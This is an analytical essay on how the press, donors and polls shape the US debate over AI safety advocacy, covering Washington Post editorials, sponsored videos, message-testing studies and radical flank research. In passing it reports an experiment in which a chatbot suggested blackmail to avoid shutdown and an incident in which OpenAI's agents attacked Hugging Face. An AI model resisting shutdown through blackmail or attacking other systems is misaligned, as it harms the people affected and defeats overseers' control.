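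Cautionary morals were 15 percentage points more common in North American AI articles than in those from other regions. The gap shrank to 5 points after Piper and Pearman adjusted for the region's more negative tone. General newsroom habit therefore seems to explain most of the gap, and something particular to AI may explain the rest. Agreement between the two models on keywords was only moderate, though human readers found most of the keywords relevant.

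Sacks claims that "propaganda money" turned Americans against AI. If donors had planted the alarm in the press, AI coverage should be unusually negative compared with other news, but in this sample it looked less negative. The sample can't rule out a smaller effect, and it ends before the resignations, hacking incidents and sponsored videos of 2025 and 2026.

Older studies mostly criticised journalists for being too friendly to the industry. Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate*, which covers eight months of reporting by six British outlets in 2018, found that most articles started from industry concerns, such as new products, and that industry supplied more sources than any other group. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes an analysis which found that 86% of 2,240 articles in three German newspapers from 2016 to 2021 presented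 AI positively. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* concludes that research gives more support to the complaint that coverage was too favourable than to computer scientists' complaint at the time that it was obsessed with "killer robots".

There is little recent evidence on who gets quoted in AI coverage. Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* counted the people quoted in one newspaper, The New York Times, over three months in early 2024. That sample is too limited to show whether safety advocates or their opponents gained access to reporters after the campaigns grew. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) notes that large-scale research on how people discuss AI is still scarce. Neither Allaham and colleagues nor Piper and Pearman counted how often journalists use "doomer" or "extremist", so the evidence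 that newsrooms spread those words still consists of individual headlines.

### The protest paradigm

Researchers call a recurring pattern in news about demonstrations the protest paradigm. Reporters dwell on costumes, chants, arrests and clashes, quote the police and officials more than the participants, and give little space to the reasons for the protest. Readers then remember the protesters as strange or dangerous. Joseph Chan and Chin-Chuan Lee described the pattern in the 1980s in a study of Hong Kong newspapers, and Douglas McLeod and James Hertog developed the idea in the United States. Coverage does not always follow this pattern, and later studies found it most often when protesters used radical tactics or wanted radical change.

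Nobody appears to have published a test of the protest paradigm on AI protests. Safety advocates would be a good subject, because PauseAI and Stop AI make similar arguments with different tactics. If the paradigm holds, Stop AI should receive more coverage but less explanation of its arguments. The subpoena that Stop AI served on Altman made national news, but one incident can't show how reporters treated dozens of ordinary protests. A test should also compare AI protests with equally small protests for other causes, since a crowd of a few dozen rarely gets serious coverage for any cause.

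Some of the paradigm's features also appear in reporting on advocates who aren't protesting. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, reprinted from The Washington Post, describes an event in Berkeley for online video makers. It introduces Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who now runs a research non-profit, gliding to the stage on inline skates in "a muscle tank and mane of golden hair". The reporter then lets Ladish explain himself at length, which the paradigm wouldn't predict.

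A later sentence is more questionable. It cites no survey for its claim that "most AI experts in academia and industry" see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. The word "imminent" may make the sentence defensible, but a reader would probably not realize from it how many of the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys take the risk seriously.

### The Washington Post's editorials

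Jeff Bezos, who bought The Washington Post in 2013, has a lot of money in AI. He is the founder, executive chairman and largest shareholder of Amazon, whose cloud business owns or leases hundreds of data centres. Common Dreams' *What's Happened to the WaPo Opinion Page Since Bezos Took the Wheel?* adds that he is co-chief executive of Project Prometheus, an AI company that has raised $18bn. A freeze on data centres would cost him money. It isn't obvious which frontier AI laws would benefit him, because Amazon is also a large investor in Anthropic, the company that most supports such laws.

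In 2025 The Washington Post agreed to let OpenAI show the newspaper's articles and links in ChatGPT for payment. OpenAI has also committed $138bn to Amazon's cloud services over several years, according to Washingtonian's *The Washington Post Loves Data Centers* (2026).

By most accounts Bezos interfered little for about ten years. According to Columbia Journalism Review, he promised at the start to keep out of the newsroom and accept the editorial board's decisions. But in October 2024 he stopped the board from endorsing Kamala Harris. In February 2025 he announced that the opinion pages would defend "personal liberties and free markets" every day and that opposing views "will be left to be published by others" (quoted in The Nation, 2025). The opinion editor resigned, and Bezos hired Adam O'Neal to replace him.

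On 25 March 2026 Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop the building and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law. Sanders's office called it "a reasonable pause" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. In an editorial that day, the Washington Post called it Sanders's "dumbest idea". Common Dreams, a left-wing site hostile to the Post's owner, Jeff Bezos, quotes this editorial and two later ones.

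- 25 March: Sanders belonged to "the lunatic fringe" and was "the leading Luddite of the 2020s".
- 8 April: After someone shot at the home of Ron Gibson, the Indianapolis councillor, the Post wrote of a "mob-like movement" against data centres and of "deranged Luddites" who turn to violence.
- 30 April: Sanders had invited two Chinese academics to speak at the Capitol about slowing AI. The Post compared this with his friendliness to the Soviets in the 1980s.

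"Lunatic fringe" means much the same as "extremist". The editorial of 8 April also linked opposition to AI with political violence, two days before the attack on Altman's home. The White House adviser who blamed "the doomers" for that attack was therefore repeating a charge that a leading newspaper had already made against a different group. The labels raised none of the hard questions that Sanders's drastic bill deserved, such as whether the data centres would simply move abroad.

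Paul Farhi, who covered the media for the Post for many years, wrote the Washingtonian article. He could not find one editorial or opinion column in six months that opposed building data centres. Some favourable pieces mentioned near the end that Bezos owns the paper, and others left it out. Farhi rarely found the OpenAI partnership mentioned in the opinion section, even in columns about ChatGPT. A Post spokesperson told him that the paper aims to state the connection in editorials that mention Amazon or Bezos "in a meaningful way". That standard does not address most of the problem, because an editorial can defend Amazon's business without naming Amazon.

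The omissions aren't limited to AI. Folkenflik (2025), writing for the broadcaster NPR in *‘Washington Post’ editorials omit a key disclosure*, reported three within two weeks. The editorials praised small nuclear reactors, self-driving cars and Trump's demolition of the White House's East Wing for a ballroom. Amazon had invested in a reactor company, owned a self-driving car company about to enter Washington, and donated to the ballroom. The Post added a disclosure to the ballroom editorial only after a journalism professor asked about it. But the paper sometimes discloses without prompting. Common Dreams reports that another editorial against Sanders's moratorium named Bezos's connection to Amazon.

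Farhi found that the Post's news reporters, by contrast, regularly disclose these ties and have written sceptically about data centres, including a front-page report in June on residents of a Columbus suburb who opposed one of Amazon's. The Post's news report on the bill, which ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* (2026), commented on political strategy without the insults. It described the bill as "laying down a marker on the populist left" amid deep public scepticism about AI. After the attack on Altman, another Post report explained that "doomers" referred to a community that researches and warns about extreme outcomes from AI. It quoted Krishnan and people who disagreed with him, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's reprint includes the disclosure about OpenAI.

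### Did Bezos shape the coverage?

Ownership gives Bezos a motive and the power to act on it, but doesn't show that he has acted. Better evidence would be a change in coverage after he bought the paper or signed a deal, a difference from the coverage of similar outlets with other owners, or internal documents and testimony from insiders.

The opinion section did change, though twelve years after the purchase, and Bezos announced the change himself. Ruth Marcus, a former deputy editor of the section, resigned because the publisher refused to run her column about it. O'Neal wrote to his new colleagues that being "reconciled" to the new direction wasn't enough and that he wanted people who were "genuinely enthusiastic". This is good evidence that an owner changed what his newspaper's opinion pages argue. But none of it mentions AI, and nobody has published an instruction from Bezos about data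 centres or AI regulation.

Bezos may not have needed to give one. The editorials under O'Neal have also opposed minimum wage increases, rent control and taxes on the rich in several countries. A board with those views would probably oppose a moratorium on data centres whoever owned Amazon. Bezos chose those views, and the board's position on AI followed from them. He may have chosen them to protect his investments, because he believes in them, or both, and it is hard for outsiders to tell.

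Criticism of the bill in other outlets also weakens the case for a specific order. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can't and won't stop AI development, and that's good* said the moratorium would damage the economy and national security. *AI Relies on Data Centers* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, called the bill "heavy-handed". Columbia Journalism Review calls Bezos an investor in the foundation that publishes Reason, so the socialist magazine Jacobin is a better comparison. According to *Writers Keep Trashing Sanders's Data Center Bill*, which defends the bill, Jacobin dismissed it as useless at home and harmful abroad, and a guest essay in The New York Times attacked it too. The Post's hostility therefore wasn't unusual. It was probably unusual to publish no opposing column for six months, but nobody seems to have counted the columns in comparable newspapers.

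The evidence about the news pages suggests the opposite. Reporters kept writing articles that Amazon would dislike, and no document or former employee cited here describes pressure on them over AI.

### Other owners and other deals

Many publishers now take money from AI companies. The Associated Press and Axel Springer, which owns Politico and Business Insider, each signed a licensing deal with OpenAI in 2023. News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, signed one in 2024, as did The Atlantic, Vox Media and TIME. The New York Times sued OpenAI for using its articles without permission, and later licensed them to Amazon.

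A publisher that relies on such payments has a reason not to offend the company that makes them. However, hostile coverage of safety advocates has come from publishers both with and without OpenAI deals. The Atlantic had a deal when it published Becker's harsh review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the Times was suing OpenAI when it published Marche's hostile one. A study could compare each paper's AI coverage before and after its deal, but none is known to exist.

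TIME shows why it is risky to guess a magazine's editorial line from its owner. Marc Benioff, whose company Salesforce sells AI software, bought the magazine in 2018, and in 2023 it published Yudkowsky's demand to shut down the whole AI industry.

Musk's AI company, xAI, bought the social network X in March 2025. Much of this dispute has taken place on X, including most of Sacks's attacks and Coxon's resignation post. A social network's owner can promote or hide posts without outsiders noticing, so the owner's influence would be harder to detect there than in a newspaper. Coxon's post reached a huge audience, so xAI at least didn't hide the best-known warning against companies like itself.

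### Donors who pay for advisers and journalists

Donors to safety advocates have also spent money where readers and legislators might not notice it. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* complained that reporters rarely mentioned the billionaires who fund organisations concerned with existential risk.

Politico was an exception. In October 2023 its reporter Brendan Bordelon described a network of AI advisers in Washington that Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, had helped fund. Much of the money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks and pays their salaries. Critics told him that the fellows could shift Congress's attention from present harms to rules that would suit the leading AI companies, with which the donors had close ties.

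These reports established who paid the fellows and where they worked, which was worth knowing while Congress was deciding how to regulate AI. They are weaker evidence of what the money achieved, because a legislator can ignore a fellow's advice and Congress passed none of the strict licensing laws that critics feared. In December 2023 Politico reported that technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, were helping to fund AI fellows in Senate offices through a scientific association. Both sides had found the same weakness in Congress, which has few technical experts of its own and accepts them from outside. Critics who attack a "doomer" network still cite the first report, but not the one about technology companies.

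Donors also fund journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, whose funders include Coefficient Giving, trains reporters, supports their work in established newsrooms and publishes Transformer, a newsletter on AI politics. Like most funded newsrooms, the centre says donors have no control over what its journalists write.

The tests applied to Bezos also apply to Transformer. It has published articles that embarrass its funders' allies, including reports on John Sherman's podcast clips and the small crowds at the movement's protests. It has also investigated the other side's finances, which its funders would welcome. None of this proves that the money has no effect on which subjects Transformer chooses. An editor who already worries about AI risk doesn't need a donor's instructions, just as O'Neal may not need Bezos's. The two cases differ mainly in scale and openness. Tarbell's grants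 support a small specialist newsletter and some reporters who answer to other editors, while Bezos owns one of the country's largest newspapers and told it which opinions to leave out.

### Sponsored videos

Since 2025 safety groups have also paid people with large online audiences to talk about AI. These paid videos can reach far more viewers than ControlAI's own, according to figures in the Post's report on the Berkeley event, in The Philadelphia Inquirer. All the videos on ControlAI's YouTube channel together received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator received 1.6 million, and an episode of the science programme SciShow that ControlAI sponsored received 1.8 million.

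The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects through a programme it started in 2025, and its application form mentions a budget of $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship, which held the Berkeley event, supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks and required 60% of their work in that time to be about AI's effects on society. Work about job losses counted, so a fellow could meet the requirement without mentioning extinction.

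Creators who accept sponsorship don't necessarily agree with the sponsor. Hank Green, who hosts SciShow, told the Post that he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone, and he has interviewed both critics of AI hype and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. ControlAI pays for sponsored videos because they reach people who weren't looking for the subject.

Online video also rewards the exaggeration that makes advocates easy to mock. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel on AI safety, told the audience in Berkeley that one of his videos had flopped. It described an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video went on to get 10 million views. The detail was real, but a title is too short to explain that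 the experiment was artificial and nobody was in danger. Critics who call the movement alarmist can also accurately quote ControlAI's own sponsored titles, such as "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You".

### Petitions against state laws

The industry's closest equivalent is Build American AI, the non-profit attached to Leading the Future. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* reports that the group's online advertisements asked people to help American AI "beat China" and keep jobs at home by giving their contact details. Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters* (2026) reported that by February 2026 the group claimed 500,000 "grassroots advocates", recruited through online petitions and similar methods. The group said supporters were phoning congressional offices and writing letters. Someone who fills in a form about beating China may know nothing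 about the federal pre-emption of state laws that the group wants, so the number is weak evidence of public support. ControlAI's totals of emails to legislators are weak evidence for the same reason.

Build American AI had about $50m in cash by the end of August and was starting an advertising campaign for data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's media programme, at $100,000 a month, would take more than 40 years to spend that much. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the institute and its allies also pay for other publicity, and Public First alone spent tens of millions of dollars on the elections. But it makes Sacks's account of a donor-funded campaign overwhelming the industry hard to believe.

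Viewers can also learn more about who funds one side than the other. ControlAI's name appears on the videos it sponsors, and the press has identified Jaan Tallinn as one of its backers. Build American AI also puts its name on its advertisements but doesn't have to reveal its donors. Federal records show that Leading the Future had given it $500,000 by the end of 2025, 1% of the cash it held the following August, but the source of the rest is not public.

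## What polls and experiments show about voters

News reports and advertisements matter to legislators mainly because of their effect on voters. People who quote polls about that effect often conflate four questions: whether voters worry about AI, whether they favour restrictions on it, how highly they rank it among other issues, and whether they will do anything about it. A voter can want strict rules on AI without considering the issue when choosing a candidate.

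### Worry

Most Americans say they are worried about AI when pollsters ask. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 71% were concerned that AI would permanently put too many people out of work. It also describes a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, in which 60% worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. In various polls, the paper reports, around 60% say they are concerned about losing control of AI. Two of its four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which ran the five-country survey and wants the public to demand action on AI risk.

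Fewer people expect AI to make their own lives worse. Change Research, a firm that polls mainly for Democrats and progressive groups, surveyed 1,741 registered voters in February 2026. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that 70% thought AI would make their lives somewhat or very different within five years. Of those, 43% expected the change to be negative and 25% positive, so about 30% of all respondents expected AI to change their lives for the worse.

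Answers about extinction depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites a YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters from July 2023, in which 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. YouGov ran the poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation. The question repeated the Center for AI Safety's statement without offering an opposing view, and such questions tend to inflate agreement. But when Harvard's undergraduate association asked 273 students about the same statement in 2024, only about 40% agreed.

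### Restrictions, even at the cost of the lead over China

In early April 2026, Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to weigh AI rules against the American lead over China. A majority preferred stricter rules even if this might mean giving up the lead. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats and independents, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it.

Swartz gives neither the size of the majority nor the exact question. This is a weakness because two rival polls on California's SB 1047 differed by 57 points, mainly because of their wording. But other polls had similar results. In March 2025, a majority of the 2,299 voters polled by Change Research preferred stricter rules even if these made American companies less competitive. Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development.

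A majority in the March 2025 survey also wanted the United States to keep its lead and to slow China's development. So voters seem to share the goal that David Sacks and President Trump set out, but disagree that it requires leaving companies alone. The question was hypothetical, though, and left out details that opponents would certainly put in their advertisements, such as how much of its lead the United States would lose and what China might do with the gain.

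People can also support the rules without believing in the catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups held in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to arguments about AI. They supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks:

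- tests of AI systems by the Department of Energy
- compulsory reports of worrying incidents
- a "kill switch" at each company
- stronger export controls on chips
- a right for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more say for citizens over data centres

Conservatives liked these specific measures better than "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some conservative men worried that nothing would hold China back if the United States restrained itself, but most of them supported a binding international agreement. Engagious does not name a sponsor or give the number of participants, and it was plainly looking for arguments for regulation. The result therefore needs confirmation from a proper sample. If it holds, ridiculing the fear of extinction would do little to reduce support for the laws that safety advocates propose.

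### How highly voters rank AI

People surveyed by the Seismic Foundation in five countries rated AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, among others. By mid-2026 AI had gained importance in the United States, but Blue Rose Research still ranked it 29th out of 39 issues.

That result can be compatible with the November exit poll, in which most voters called AI and data centres at least a major factor, because a ranking forces people to choose between issues, while a voter can call any number of them a major factor. The exit poll's mention of data centres probably raised the figure too, since data centres are unpopular. According to ZNetwork's *The Data Center Fight Is Going Global*, 71% of Americans told Gallup they would oppose an AI data centre in their area, compared with 53% for a nuclear plant.

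Trippenbach and colleagues think the low ranking matters a great deal, because officials and lobbyists tend to decide questions that the public doesn't consider important. They also argue that most people see AI as one of several things that make life feel less secure, alongside the cost of living and a sense that the system serves other people, rather than as a separate problem. If they are right, a pollster who asks people to rank "AI" will miss some of the concern, because a voter who fears losing a job to AI may answer "unemployment".

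### Do extinction stories distract from present harm?

Hoes and Gilardi tested the AI ethics researchers' complaint that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's immediate harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain, and balanced the samples for ideology and gender.

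Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with opening paragraphs, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that writing style would not differ between the groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

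Extinction headlines slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the complaint were right, ratings of immediate harm should have fallen at the same time. The table compares those ratings for people who read extinction headlines and people who read none.

| Rating of immediate harm | Scale | Study | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
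|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 to 5 | First | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | 1 to 5 | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 1 to 10 | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 1 to 10 | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 1 to 10 | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 1 to 10 | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 1 to 10 | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted theirs upwards because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by luck. Only the first row has a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, and its difference is in the opposite direction to the complaint. The one fall, in the second study, has a p-value just above the threshold, and it did not reappear in the larger third study.

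This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about bias or job losses, but it can't rule out a slower effect from years of such coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI as if it were human, accepts the finding as evidence about individuals but points out that institutions could still be distracted. A foundation or a ministry has a fixed budget, and money it spends on one kind of risk isn't available for the other.

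Participants in all groups, even those who had just read about extinction, thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so. Advocates who lead with extinction therefore start with the danger their audience finds less believable.

### Which warnings move people to act

Besides reviewing polls, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages, so every message appeared about 3,500 times.

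Of the six themes, jobs did best on average, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, followed by inequality and mental health, and existential risk came last. Existential risk ranked last or second-last for most groups, though it came fourth among 18-to-24-year-olds.

The method shows only which messages people prefer to others. A message about extinction could persuade many people and still come last if the other five themes persuaded more. The test also measured what people found compelling, not what they did, because no one had to sign or send anything. Each theme had only three messages, so a single one could noticeably change the theme's score. One message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, lowered the score of the mental health theme. Without it, the theme would have scored about zero, meaning that people picked its messages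 as best and worst equally often. Different extinction messages might have done somewhat better too.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons for the weak result: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They acknowledge inferring these reasons from research on other subjects. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is a counterexample to the first reason because it did affect public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that people in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities, so nuclear war was less remote from their experience than an AI takeover is now.

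In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest, ran a randomised trial of 11 arguments about harm from AI with 3,467 British adults. The lab wanted to compare the arguments' effects on what people intended to do and on real steps such as signing a petition, according to *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, its funding request on Manifund. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a petition for AI regulation.

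The lab scored each argument on an index of willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. Because the top score is exactly 100, the lab probably scored the other arguments relative to the strongest one. The index therefore shows that extinction did much less than environmental harm to make people willing to act. It doesn't show that 14% of people would act after reading about extinction. Working out how many would requires the number of signatures for each argument.

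A ZNetwork article that the lab helped write adds that anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety. This part of the result is a correlation, because people weren't randomly assigned to feel angry, and those already inclined to act may get angry more easily. If anger does lead people to act, that would help explain why a nearby data centre motivates them more than the end of the world does, since local residents have a particular company and council to be angry with.

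The lab's funders included the Climate Emergency Fund, which, according to ZNetwork, has moved more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI. A result that ranks environmental harm first suits that funder well. But the lab had registered its plan in advance, which left it less room to choose a convenient result. Extinction also came last in the study by Trippenbach and colleagues, although their motive is to reduce catastrophic risk. The two studies don't contradict each other about jobs, since Trippenbach and colleagues didn't test environmental harm. Their focus groups may explain why worry about jobs produces less action than it might. Participants cared a lot about losing work to AI, but tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

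Both studies predate the main events of 2026. Engagious held the first round of its focus groups in late July, two weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face but before the full story was known. Participants heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei did, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the second round, in August, Engagious replaced this argument with an account of the attack. Most participants hadn't heard about it, and many were horrified. Engagious says they no longer saw talk of catastrophe as implausible "fearmongering".

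There was no control group, and the script changed in other ways between the rounds, so the result can't be attributed to the attack alone. Still, it suggests that the extinction argument may be weak mainly when it rests on the word of people the audience distrusts. Trippenbach and colleagues report that 42% of people in the five countries they surveyed thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did.

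### An hour with the argument

A single sentence in a survey is unlikely to persuade people that AI could cause human extinction. On 11 March 2026, an audience at Harvard heard a longer case from Nate Soares, who spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered the same survey before and after the event.

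The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% afterwards. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it. The 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject changed most, with 9 raising their estimate and none lowering it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

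These people had chosen to attend an event about a book that predicts everyone's death, so their reaction is weak evidence about voters who would never attend. The study also had no control group, such as people who answered twice without hearing Soares, or who heard a talk arguing the opposite. Although the survey was anonymous, some may have raised their estimates because they had just spent an hour with the speaker and guessed what he hoped for. Soares also wrote the study with Kestin, and nobody surveyed the audience again a month later.

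Even so, the shift among newcomers fits what ControlAI found in Parliament, where about half the uncommitted politicians signed its statement after a 45-minute briefing. The argument may need more time than an advertisement or a petition allows. If so, it would work better with legislators and their staff than with the general public, and one test of a short message can't show that the argument is useless in every setting.

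### Radical protesters and their moderate allies

Advocates also disagree about whether drastic demands and disruptive protests help or hurt moderate groups. The best evidence on this radical flank effect comes from the climate movement.

In November 2022, Just Stop Oil supporters repeatedly stopped traffic on the M25 motorway around London by climbing its overhead gantries. Markus Ostarek, Brent Simpson and colleagues, some of them from Social Change Lab, used YouGov surveys of the same people before and after the protests. They reported in Nature Sustainability in 2024 that people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a much milder group. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose from about 50% to about 53%. The whole country was exposed to the news, so the study had no unexposed group for comparison, and something else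 that month may have contributed to the rise.

Experiments can deal with that problem. Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg described fictional animal rights and climate groups to 2,772 people, and published the results in PNAS Nexus in 2022. Participants liked a moderate group better when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. A radical agenda on its own did not have this effect.

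In 2020, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff published six experiments on several causes, which found that extreme protest reduced support for the movement that used it. Observers thought the protesters less moral and identified with them less. In a 2022 University of Pennsylvania survey, 46% of Americans said that disruptive but nonviolent climate protests reduced their support for action on climate change, and 13% said the protests increased it. People are poor judges of what changes their minds, so the experiments are better evidence than the survey.

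It is doubtful how far the good effect carries over to AI. Yudkowsky, the best-known radical in the AI debate, makes radical demands but doesn't use radical tactics. If radical demands don't help moderates, his call for a worldwide shutdown doesn't make a transparency law look more reasonable, though some of his defenders might hope it does. Stop AI uses disruptive tactics, but a comparison influences only people who know both groups, and far fewer people have heard of Stop AI than had heard of Just Stop Oil. There is also no moderate AI group as familiar and widely liked as Friends of the Earth to benefit from the comparison.

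The audience must also be able to tell the moderates from the radicals. This was easy in the experiments because the researchers described each group separately. A listener who hears everyone from Amodei to Yudkowsky called a "doomer" can't make the comparison that helps moderates, and may blame all of them for the worst one. So a broad label could make a radical flank hurt the moderates it would otherwise have helped. This is a guess based on how the effect is supposed to work, and the researchers didn't test it.

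### Does the label work?

None of the experiments described so far compared voters who were told that an advocate was a "doomer" or an "extremist" with voters who were not. None of them varied a candidate's position on AI or the source of the candidate's money. The people who use the label may believe it works, but they have not published evidence that it does.

Research on other activists gives some reason to think that calling advocates extremist could make voters less receptive to them. In a 2013 study by Nadia Bashir and colleagues, Americans read an article urging a greener way of life. They were less willing to follow its advice when the writer fitted the stereotype of a militant environmentalist than when he seemed milder. However, they judged the writer from a description of his activities. An insult from an opponent might have a weaker effect, particularly if voters distrust the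 opponent, and many don't know what a "doomer" is.

In Engagious's second round, the script acknowledged that AI risk sounds like Hollywood. Participants then mentioned *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* but were still persuaded. This weakly suggests that acknowledging the resemblance first may weaken the related charge that AI risk is science fiction. However, the same script also included the Hugging Face story, which may have been what persuaded them.

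A proper experiment would describe an invented candidate for Congress and vary these details at random:

- The demand: published safety plans, or a ban on superintelligence.
- The attack: none, an ordinary objection that the law would cost jobs, the word "doomer", or the word "extremist".
- The attacker: a super PAC funded by AI investors, or a newspaper.
- The candidate's backers: not mentioned, donors linked to effective altruism, or employees of an AI company.

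The experiment needs the ordinary objection for comparison, because any attack may cost a candidate some support and researchers have to isolate what the label adds. Participants would then say whether they would vote for the candidate, whether they supported the law, and whether they thought the candidate approved of violence. Researchers would ask them again a week later to see whether the effect lasted, and would ask a few questions at the end to find out who knew what "doomer" meant.

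Such an experiment would have to be large. If half of voters support the candidate without a label, having the usual 80% chance of detecting a five-point drop takes about 1,600 people for each version being compared. Testing whether the label reduces support for a moderate candidate by five points more than for a radical one takes about 3,100 people in each of four groups, or roughly 12,500 in total, which is only slightly more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

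If the label "extremist" lowered support for a candidate who wanted only published safety plans, and also made people think the candidate approved of violence, it would be working by making voters confuse what the candidate wants with how the candidate would pursue it. If only the candidate who wanted a ban lost support, voters would probably be reacting to the policy, and an accurate description of it would lower support about as much.
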